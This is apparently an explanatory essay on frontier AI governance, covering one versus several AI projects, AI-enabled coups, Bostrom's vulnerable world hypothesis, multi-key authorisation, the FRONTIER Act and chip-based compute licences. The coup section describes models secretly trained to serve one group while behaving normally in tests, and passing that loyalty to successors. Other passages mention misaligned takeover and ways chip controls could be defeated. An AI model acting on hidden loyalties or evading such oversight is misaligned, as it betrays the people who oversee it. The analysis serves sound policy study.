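A single project would have no Western competitors to race against, so it could spend more time on safety. But teams within it might still compete, and regulation could slow companies down without merging them. Competition can also improve safety when companies examine one another's products or try to look more responsible than their rivals.

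Centralisation could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Combining all its computing power might give the United States a larger lead, which it could later use to pause development. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a large bureaucracy might innovate more slowly. American leaders who had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause.

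One reader of the analysis replied that the main benefit of merging the projects would be a slower pace, citing nuclear fusion research, which the reader said had slowed drastically once one large programme took most of the money. Another reader answered that fusion may have become centralised because it was difficult and expensive. The comparison therefore doesn't establish whether a single AI project would be slower. People who want a single project in order to beat China hope it would be faster.

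A single project would have fewer perimeters to defend and probably more government help with security. Hadshar and Davidson thought that a thief would find it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but would have more reason to try. Critics answered that when several companies have equally capable models, a thief only needs to rob the one with the worst security. This is a good argument for a single project, but also for strict security rules at every company, which a gatekeeper could impose.

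Hadshar and Davidson were more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would control more resources than any one of several competitors, work more closely with the government, and have less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else. Mainly because of this concentration of power, they concluded that one project was probably worse than several, though they stressed that they were very unsure.

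Critics objected that this conclusion assumes people will remain in control of the AI. If a misaligned system took over, the division of power among humans would hardly matter, so anyone who thinks a takeover is likely should give more weight to safety and less to pluralism. Another objection was that a government project might be badly led, because it would answer to whoever was in office, and a president might appoint someone who did not understand the dangers.

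The project's designers could limit its power. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. The government could also forbid the project to lobby or invest in the media. One reader proposed limiting the project to training the basic models and testing them for catastrophic risks, with more than five companies doing everything else. But these protections would be policies that the people in charge could abandon once the project was powerful. Cybersyn's factories had the same problem, because their freedom depended on time limits that someone in Santiago could change.

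The protections might be harder to remove if several countries shared control. Another Forethought report, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), uses the example of Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications system. Its members set it up in 1964 under an interim agreement. The United States began with about 61% of the votes and lost its majority under the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973. An interim body lets countries begin before they know enough to write a permanent constitution. The United States gained partners and kept the leading role at first, while its allies gained a share of the system and a date for renegotiation.

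The renegotiation is the weak point, because a country that hosted the only advanced AI project might be able to refuse to share power later, which a communications satellite did not enable the United States to do. It would therefore matter where the computers stood and whether any one member could run the models alone.

### When is one project less risky than five?

Some of the case for a single project can be expressed as a simple calculation. If each of five independent projects has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is

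1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

One project with the same 2% chance is 7.6 percentage points safer, so merging the five is worthwhile only if it adds less than about that much other risk, such as the risk of a coup. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the calculation shows which assumptions matter.

One of them is that the projects' risks are independent, but the five might use the same training methods and overlook the same flaw. Suppose a shared cause has a 1% chance of making all five fail, and independent risks bring each project's total to 2%. The chance of at least one disaster then falls to 5.9%. If the whole risk is shared, the chance falls to 2%, and merging the projects would not reduce it further.

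The projects may also differ in risk. Suppose that four have a 1% chance of disaster and the fifth has a 6% chance, which keeps the average at 2%. The combined risk hardly changes, but it now matters a great deal which project survives.

| Assumption | Five projects | One project | Other risk that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 2% each | 9.6% | 2% | 7.6 points |
| About half of each project's risk is shared | 5.9% | 2% | 3.9 points |
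| All of the risk is shared | 2% | 2% | None |
| Unequal, and a careful project survives | 9.7% | 1% | 8.7 points |
| Unequal, and the careless project survives | 9.7% | 6% | 3.7 points |

In the unequal case, a gatekeeper could also block the careless project and leave the other four. The combined risk would fall to 3.9%, lower than if the careless project became the only one. This would give most of the benefit of merging without creating a monopoly, but only if the gatekeeper can tell which project is careless, and Westover and Sheffield object that it can't.

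The calculation also assumes that each project takes the risk only once. A project that trained five models in succession, each with an independent 2% chance of disaster, would face the same 9.6% risk as five projects that trained one each. A single organisation reduces the risk only if it builds fewer dangerous models or builds them more carefully.

### AI-enabled coups

The other risk in the calculation includes a few people using the project to seize power. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar examined how this might happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought. Anyone who wants to take over a country has always needed help from soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse. The Moscow coup of August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, plotters would need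 far fewer supporters.

The report identifies three developments that would make a coup easier. The first is an AI workforce that is loyal to one leader. For example, military robots that obey only the head of state could not hesitate as the troops in Moscow did. The second is AI with secret loyalties. Someone at the developer might train a model to secretly serve a particular person or group while behaving normally in tests, and if that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. The third is a small group having exclusive access to AI abilities such as planning strategy, designing weapons or breaking into computers.

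A head of state could use these advantages to remove the remaining checks on an elected government. Company leaders or military officers could do the same, although company leaders would first have to gain control of armed force or get AI systems into the armed services.

A single project makes exclusive access more likely because nobody outside it has comparable AI. It also makes secret loyalties harder to find, because there are no rival developers with the expertise to examine its models and a commercial reason to expose faults. Forethought's earlier analysis made both points, and added that the project would probably be so close to the government that the two would no longer check each other.

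Having several projects does not remove the danger, and in one respect increases it. Five companies have five sets of leaders who might try to take power, just as five projects create five chances of an accident. Davidson and his colleagues' argument depends on the other four companies being able to detect and resist the attempt. That is plausible if the companies are about equally strong, but much less so if one is far ahead.

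The report recommends that developers and governments agree on rules against using AI for a coup, train models to refuse to help with one, and search them for hidden loyalties. It also recommends giving several institutions access to powerful AI, so that a legislature or court is not helpless against an executive that has it. For military systems, it suggests buying from several suppliers, so that no single supplier can disable or direct the whole force.

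Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, and the worst versions require AI that can replace most of a government's staff. The argument is still useful for judging current proposals, because a project would have to adopt the protections before it had that kind of AI. Its leaders would have much less reason to accept restraints afterwards.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

A single global project would still not control everybody who might misuse a dangerous technology. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Nick Bostrom considered what such control would require. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that discovers it, and people cannot put a ball back. In the argument that more AI projects mean more chances of disaster, each AI model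 is a ball drawn from the urn.

Bostrom's best-known example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Real ones need uranium or plutonium that is very hard to produce. He asked what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could release the same energy by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A few people would want to destroy a city, and no government could ban glass, metal and electricity.

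The hypothesis holds that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, countries can't reliably solve problems that require global cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that at least a few would cause mass destruction.

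Nuclear weapons that were easy to make would be dangerous because individuals could use them. With other black balls, the danger would come from the actions of states or large populations. A weapon might give a decisive advantage to whichever country struck first, or many people might together ruin the climate through an activity that benefits each of them slightly. A technology could also have a danger that nobody recognises before using it.

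Bostrom discussed four responses: restricting technological development, changing the range of people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He thought the first two had limited promise. Policing would have to stop nearly every individual who tried to use an easily made weapon. If one person in ten million would use such a weapon, a world of 8 billion people would have 800 attackers. A police force that stopped 99% of them would still miss eight.

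To show what this might require, he described a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI would analyse the recordings. Human officers would examine anything suspicious and could send police. Such a system would come close to total control. A worldwide authority would also have to prevent any country from sheltering people who refused to take part.

Bostrom wrote that vulnerability is one reason for stronger policing and global governance, but that other reasons may outweigh it. He warned that such a system could help a dictator or let a majority impose its beliefs on everyone else, and that a global tyranny could itself be an existential catastrophe, one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. He did not claim that the hypothesis is true or recommend building the panopticon now.

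The economist Bryan Caplan had focused on this last danger in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008). He argued that competition from freer countries helps bring down totalitarian states, because their citizens and leaders can see that other people live better. A totalitarian world government would face no such competition and might last indefinitely. Bostrom's system would therefore reduce the risk of one kind of permanent disaster while raising the risk of another, and nobody has good estimates of either risk.

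Errors would also be a serious problem. A worldwide system that wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each year would accuse 8 million innocent people. As in Xinjiang, frightened officials might have little reason to clear them. Better AI might make fewer mistakes, but it would not give officials more reason to correct them.

A third reply is to shift the balance from attack towards defence. Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, argued in "My techno-optimism" (2023) for speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone central power, such as secure software and better ventilation against airborne disease. Bostrom also supported developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. This approach is much easier to combine with a free society, but it doesn't completely answer Bostrom's example, because no known defence protects a city from a nuclear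 weapon that a neighbour can make at home.

Bostrom's argument for extreme measures therefore depends on whether such a black ball exists and whether governments would have any warning. If it exists, the argument is hard to dismiss, but if it does not, the world would have accepted a permanent risk of tyranny for protection it never needed. He suggested that countries could develop the ability to expand surveillance quickly without yet using it. That would avoid some of the harm, but the system would still be ready for a future dictator to use.

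## Designs that divide control

Multi-party authorisation is meant to ensure that nobody can operate a system alone. This would make it harder for a future dictator to misuse a surveillance system or a powerful AI model. The two-person rule for nuclear weapons works on this principle, but it requires both officers to be present. If a system has more key holders than required signatures, it can still work when someone is ill or unreachable.

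### Three keys out of five

Suppose a developer can run a dangerous new model only if enough of five key holders approve. Each holder is unavailable 5% of the time and, separately, has a 5% chance of being corrupt, meaning they would approve a request that should be refused. One holder's absence or corruption does not affect the others.

If the rule requires three approvals, a valid request fails only when at least three holders are unavailable. There are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the chance that exactly three are away is

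10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.113%

Adding the chances that four or all five are away gives 0.116%. The same calculation gives the chance that at least three are corrupt and could approve a wrongful request.

| Approvals required | Valid request fails | Wrongful request could succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
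| 5 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |

A single key holder would have a 5% chance of each kind of failure, so requiring three of five key holders to agree makes each about 40 times less likely. Requiring all five almost eliminates the risk from corruption but blocks nearly a quarter of valid requests.

Honest disagreement could cause more trouble than absence. If each available holder also refuses one valid request in five, the three-of-five rule fails about 9% of the time. Designers can reduce the damage from such deadlocks by requiring fewer keys to stop something than to start it. For example, one holder might be able to pause a model for a day, while a longer pause would need three. The one-day limit matters because there is a 23% chance that at least one of the five holders is corrupt.

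These figures assume the holders are independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that one person can pressure all five, perhaps a president who can dismiss them. The chance of a wrongful approval rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%, and it stays at about 1% even if the rule requires all five keys. If the whole 5% risk comes from shared pressure, five keys are no safer than one. Redundant servers with a shared fault have the same problem. It therefore matters a great deal who appoints, pays and can prosecute the holders, and adding a sixth under the same president would reduce the risk very little.

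ICANN uses a rule of this kind to protect the Domain Name System. Volunteers from several countries help unlock the equipment that signs the records at the top of the system. Each of the two sites has seven volunteers, and at least three have to take part. In February 2020, ICANN postponed a signing because a safe would not open. Two months later, the pandemic stopped the volunteers from travelling, so several sent their keys to ICANN's staff and watched the signing remotely. The system kept working, but the volunteers had temporarily given up the physical separation that the rule was meant to provide.

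### Separating the tester from the decider

Key holders all have the same power, but control can also be divided among bodies with different powers. One body tests a model, a second decides whether to restrict it and a third enforces the decision. A dishonest tester can mislead the decider but can't shut anything down, and a decider who ignores the tests leaves a record of doing so.

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would divide oversight of AI developers among several bodies. Independent verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would assess the largest developers. The commerce secretary would decide whether to issue an emergency order, and the attorney general would enforce it in court. The assessments would apply to companies that, over three years, had revenue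 above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion developing AI.

A verifier would have access to a company's staff, systems and unredacted records. It would report at least every six months and send each report to the company and the department at the same time, so the company couldn't hold back a bad one. It would also examine models that the company uses only internally, so it could look into tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face. If the verifier concluded a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary.

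Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers this the most promising proposal so far. He likes that it licenses organisations to judge whether a company's safety plan is adequate instead of writing technical standards into law, because the best tests will change.

But each company would hire its own verifier. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, raises this problem with a similar plan OpenAI published in June. An auditor may go easy on the company that pays it, and few organisations are qualified to audit frontier models. Khan points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government staff could assess them directly, perhaps faster and more independently.

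The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the conflict of interest. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate protection, unless the verifier had warned the company and the company had failed to act. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems. But the bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing the licence would be the main penalty for careless work.

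Khan also objects that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan can't block a release. If an evaluation runs late, the company may release the model anyway, so the check is weakest when the evaluator is busiest. Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act couldn't block a release either, but the commerce secretary could. The secretary could also ignore a referral or act without one, so the bill shares information much more widely than it shares the power to decide.

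### The Illinois audits and a possible gap

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the annual audits don't begin until 1 January 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). These penalties are small for the companies concerned, so the publication of audit results, which the law also regulates, may influence them more.

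A company with an undemanding safety plan can easily pass an audit that only checks whether it follows that plan. The FRONTIER Act includes an annual audit of this kind for a wider group of developers, but for the largest ones the verifier also judges whether the plan is good enough.

As introduced, the bill would also have stopped states from imposing their own audit and reporting duties on AI developers. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the Illinois law among the bill's targets. But the department would have had about six months to write the licensing rules for federal verifiers, and the largest developers would not have needed a verifier until a year after it licensed the first one with room for clients. Khan warns about this kind of gap, in which Congress removes state rules before the federal ones work.

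Trahan has since changed her position. Her 19 November outline would let stricter state laws survive, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. As of 1 December, she had not published a full text and neither chamber had passed the original bill. That bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless Congress acts first, so the next Congress will probably start with a new one.

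Overlapping state and federal audits would give one auditor a chance to find a problem that another missed. They would also cost companies more and might give conflicting results, but some duplication seems worthwhile while auditing methods are so new.

### Investigators who can't give orders

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and can subpoena evidence, but it doesn't regulate airlines or railways. It publishes its findings and recommends changes, and other agencies decide whether to require them. This separation lets the NTSB criticise a regulator's rules without having to defend rules of its own.

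The drawback is that others can take decades to act. After two trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the NTSB called for technology that could automatically stop a train in danger. Congress required it on many lines only in 2008, after a collision in Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people. The railways finished installing it at the end of 2020. An investigator with regulatory power might have acted sooner, but it would also have had a stake in whether its own rules were blamed for later accidents.

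The NTSB also depends on its members being protected from removal. In May 2025, President Trump removed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, before the end of his term. The board went on investigating accidents, but members who think they could lose their jobs may be more careful about criticising the administration.

Many people suggest the NTSB as a model for AI. Leicht is more enthusiastic about giving similar powers to outside organisations. After the attack on Hugging Face, two private research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined what went wrong at OpenAI. He notes that many safety researchers trusted them more than they would have trusted an ill-equipped intelligence agency. But private groups have no power to demand evidence, so a company that wanted to hide something could choose not to invite them.

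### Emergency orders with limits

An investigation comes too late for a danger that is hours away, so someone may need the power to stop a model before the evidence is complete. That power is less dangerous if each order is narrow, states its evidence, expires on a fixed date and is open to appeal. The FRONTIER Act as introduced contains a version of all four:

- An order may cover only certain users, uses or means of access, and the secretary must lift any part that is not needed to prevent an imminent catastrophe. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
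- A provisional order has to state its preliminary basis. A final order needs a written finding with the facts behind it. Congress receives either kind within three days.
- A provisional order lapses after at most 45 days. A final order lapses after 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.
- The developer can request a hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order and show the developer the information behind it. A federal court can review the final order.

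If these rules had applied to the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce might still have acted on 12 June 2026 without warning Anthropic, since the bill waives notice when the danger is too imminent. But Commerce would have had to describe the danger in its letter and state what, if anything, Anthropic could do to end the restriction. Anthropic could also have asked the secretary to readmit its British employees and would have received an answer within 14 days.

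The courts would not have helped much. Under the bill, a court can't review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on constitutional grounds. Until then, the only appeal is a hearing before an officer whom the secretary may choose. The 18-day shutdown could therefore have begun and ended without any judge reviewing it. The delay has some justification, because a judge who wrongly suspended a valid order might allow a catastrophe. But a court could review the order within a few days and leave it in force until it ruled, which would remove most of that risk.

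Expiry dates are also weak if the person who issued an order can keep renewing it. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors have renewed it every year since. The FRONTIER Act doesn't limit the number of renewals, although each one needs new findings and courts can review it. Requiring a vote in Congress after the second or third renewal would be a stronger limit.

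Under the bill, no federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe except by following these rules. A developer could sue over an order that broke them. But this protection depends on the government's reason for acting. If officials described a restriction as ordinary export control and gave no details, as in June, the developer would first have to convince a court that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason.

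A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Rep. Ted Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill might not have covered that attack, because it applies only to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. If Congress passed both bills without reconciling them, Commerce and Homeland Security could both claim authority over the same emergency, or each could wait for the other to act.

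### Civilian agencies, Congress and outside experts

Leicht expects governments to take more control of frontier AI whatever anyone does, so he proposes remedies to spread that control. He admits that none is sufficient on its own.

Leicht wants civilian agencies to stay involved, because Congress and the public can oversee the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI more easily than they can oversee the NSA. Decisions about which models count as dangerous will be classified, and Leicht thinks this secrecy will reinforce itself, because an intelligence agency can say that only its staff know enough to judge a model, and nobody without a security clearance can check. He also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, including people whose work connects AI companies with the defence establishment.

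He would also like Congress to pass a minimal law soon, even an imperfect one, and considers the FRONTIER Act the best available. Laws that Congress writes during a crisis tend to give the executive more power, and he cites the PATRIOT Act, passed within weeks of the September 2001 attacks. He wrote this in August, and Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law by December. In November, House members set up an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to find out what causes AI incidents and inform Congress. As an informal group, it can't compel a company to answer.

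Leicht's advice to hurry and Khan's warning against passing the easy parts of a law first are less opposed than they seem, because whether they conflict depends on which parts come first. Congress could limit emergency orders now, since a deadline or a written explanation requires no new science. It makes more sense to delay overriding state laws until federal evaluators have methods that work.

They disagree more seriously about who should test the models. Leicht wants a market of outside evaluators to become better at testing than the NSA, which would weaken the argument for leaving it to intelligence agencies. Khan sees little need for such a market with so few developers. Khan worries mainly about evaluators who depend on the companies, and Leicht about evaluators who depend on the executive. Having both CAISI and an outside organisation test the most dangerous models would give some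 protection against both problems, and with about five developers it shouldn't cost too much.

### Several overlapping authorities

Political scientists call an arrangement with several independent, overlapping authorities polycentric. Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, spent much of her career studying how such arrangements worked in practice. In the early 1970s, many American reformers wanted to merge small police departments into large ones, which they expected to be more professional and efficient. Ostrom and her students compared three small towns next to Indianapolis, each with its own police, to similar neighbourhoods patrolled by the much larger city force. Residents of the small towns generally reported better service, including faster responses.

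Her group later studied policing in 80 metropolitan areas and found that many departments shared some services. Small forces patrolled well but often relied on larger organisations for crime laboratories and training. So the research supports having many local authorities for some tasks and a few large ones for others.

Frontier AI differs from policing in ways that limit the comparison. Residents can tell whether a police officer came when they called, but nobody can easily see whether an evaluator has prevented a catastrophe. A bad police department mostly harms its own town, while a careless AI regulator in one state could put people everywhere at risk. If there are many regulators, a company may look for the least demanding one.

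In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose a polycentric system for AI that borrows from constitutional law. They argue that some AI systems already shape society so much that policymakers should treat them as a fourth actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. Their argument is based on what the systems do, such as screening job applicants and deciding on loans, and doesn't assume that they are conscious or have rights. They trace five kinds of power among the four actors: economic, epistemic (over knowledge), narrative, authoritative and physical. They then look for places where AI has upset the balance.

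Their remedy combines the separation of powers with federalism, so that the actors can check one another. They limit the argument to liberal democracies with market economies, whose institutions can already divide power. They also object that much existing regulation starts when a product reaches the market, after its developers have made the most important choices.

A federal system still has a centre, and AI governance needs one for some tasks, such as setting a common definition of a serious incident. Khan notes that today's voluntary commitments and state laws don't share definitions or reporting formats. If each state used its own definition, a company might have to report an accident in Illinois but not in New York, and nobody could reliably count how many had happened. Even Baran's network, which had no control room, needed a common message format. Agreeing on a definition can be slow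 even with one authority. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and Khan finds that four years later the government had still not settled what counts as one.

Divided systems also make it harder to know whom to blame. Calling AI an actor could make this worse, since a company might blame its system when something goes wrong. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say the law is already unclear about who is responsible when a firm lets AI make its decisions. Legislators can reduce the problem by making one office responsible for each decision and giving it a deadline. If the office doesn't act in time, the decision could pass to another authority, much as unsolved problems moved up a level in Cybersyn.

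### Keys built into chips

All these arrangements rely on knowing what a company is training. Developers could lie about that, but training takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which could keep records. In "What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?" (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors could later compare the fingerprints with the developer's account of the training and repeat small parts of it to see whether the results match.

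Other researchers have suggested chips that need a licence to keep working. Combining the two ideas with a three-of-five rule might work like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key, along with the public keys of five holders, which might be governments and independent institutions. A chip can use a public key to check a signature but not to forge one.
2. A developer requests a licence for certain chips, a certain amount of computing and a fixed period. If three holders sign it, the chips accept it.
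3. Each chip counts its calculations and signs a log of them. When the allowance or the period runs out, it slows down until it receives a new licence.
4. Inspectors combine the logs, compare them with the developer's records and visit a random sample of chips.

Inspectors need the combined logs because they can't tell from one chip's log whether the chip is part of a large project. The FRONTIER Act covers models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 2.9 million days to do that many, but 30,000 such chips would need 96 days. A developer that spread the work over several data centres with different owners might escape notice unless inspectors could see all the logs.

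A simpler check uses a chip's response time to limit how far away it can be. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a trusted server sends a chip a message and gets a reply within two thousandths of a second, the round trip is at most 600 kilometres, so the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres away. The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported advanced chips, and lawmakers proposed adding its provisions to the annual US defence bill, as Lau and colleagues report. Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, has said that it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are. These measures are meant to enforce American export controls and don't divide authority among several parties.

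Engineers already know how to sign messages and count calculations. It is much less certain that a chip can protect its secrets from an owner with plenty of time. In October 2025, university researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract keys from servers with Intel and AMD security features. A government would have far more money. Chips already in use also lack the full set of features and will remain useful for years.

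The manufacturer could also undermine the scheme. If it can change a chip's software without the key holders' approval, it can remove the licence check and make the five keys useless. To prevent this, the chip would have to reject any software update that three holders had not signed, and the holders would need to inspect the design themselves. Even then, an attacker who found a flaw common to every chip might be able to shut down data centres all over the world.

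If a serious quarrel led three holders to refuse to sign, the licences would run out. The scheme could not be enforced if the chips kept running anyway, but if they slowed down, any three holders could disrupt everyone's AI services. Exempting small jobs and existing services would help hospitals and businesses, but inspectors would need to reliably distinguish training a new model from running an old one, and nobody has yet shown that they could do this when a developer is trying to fool them.
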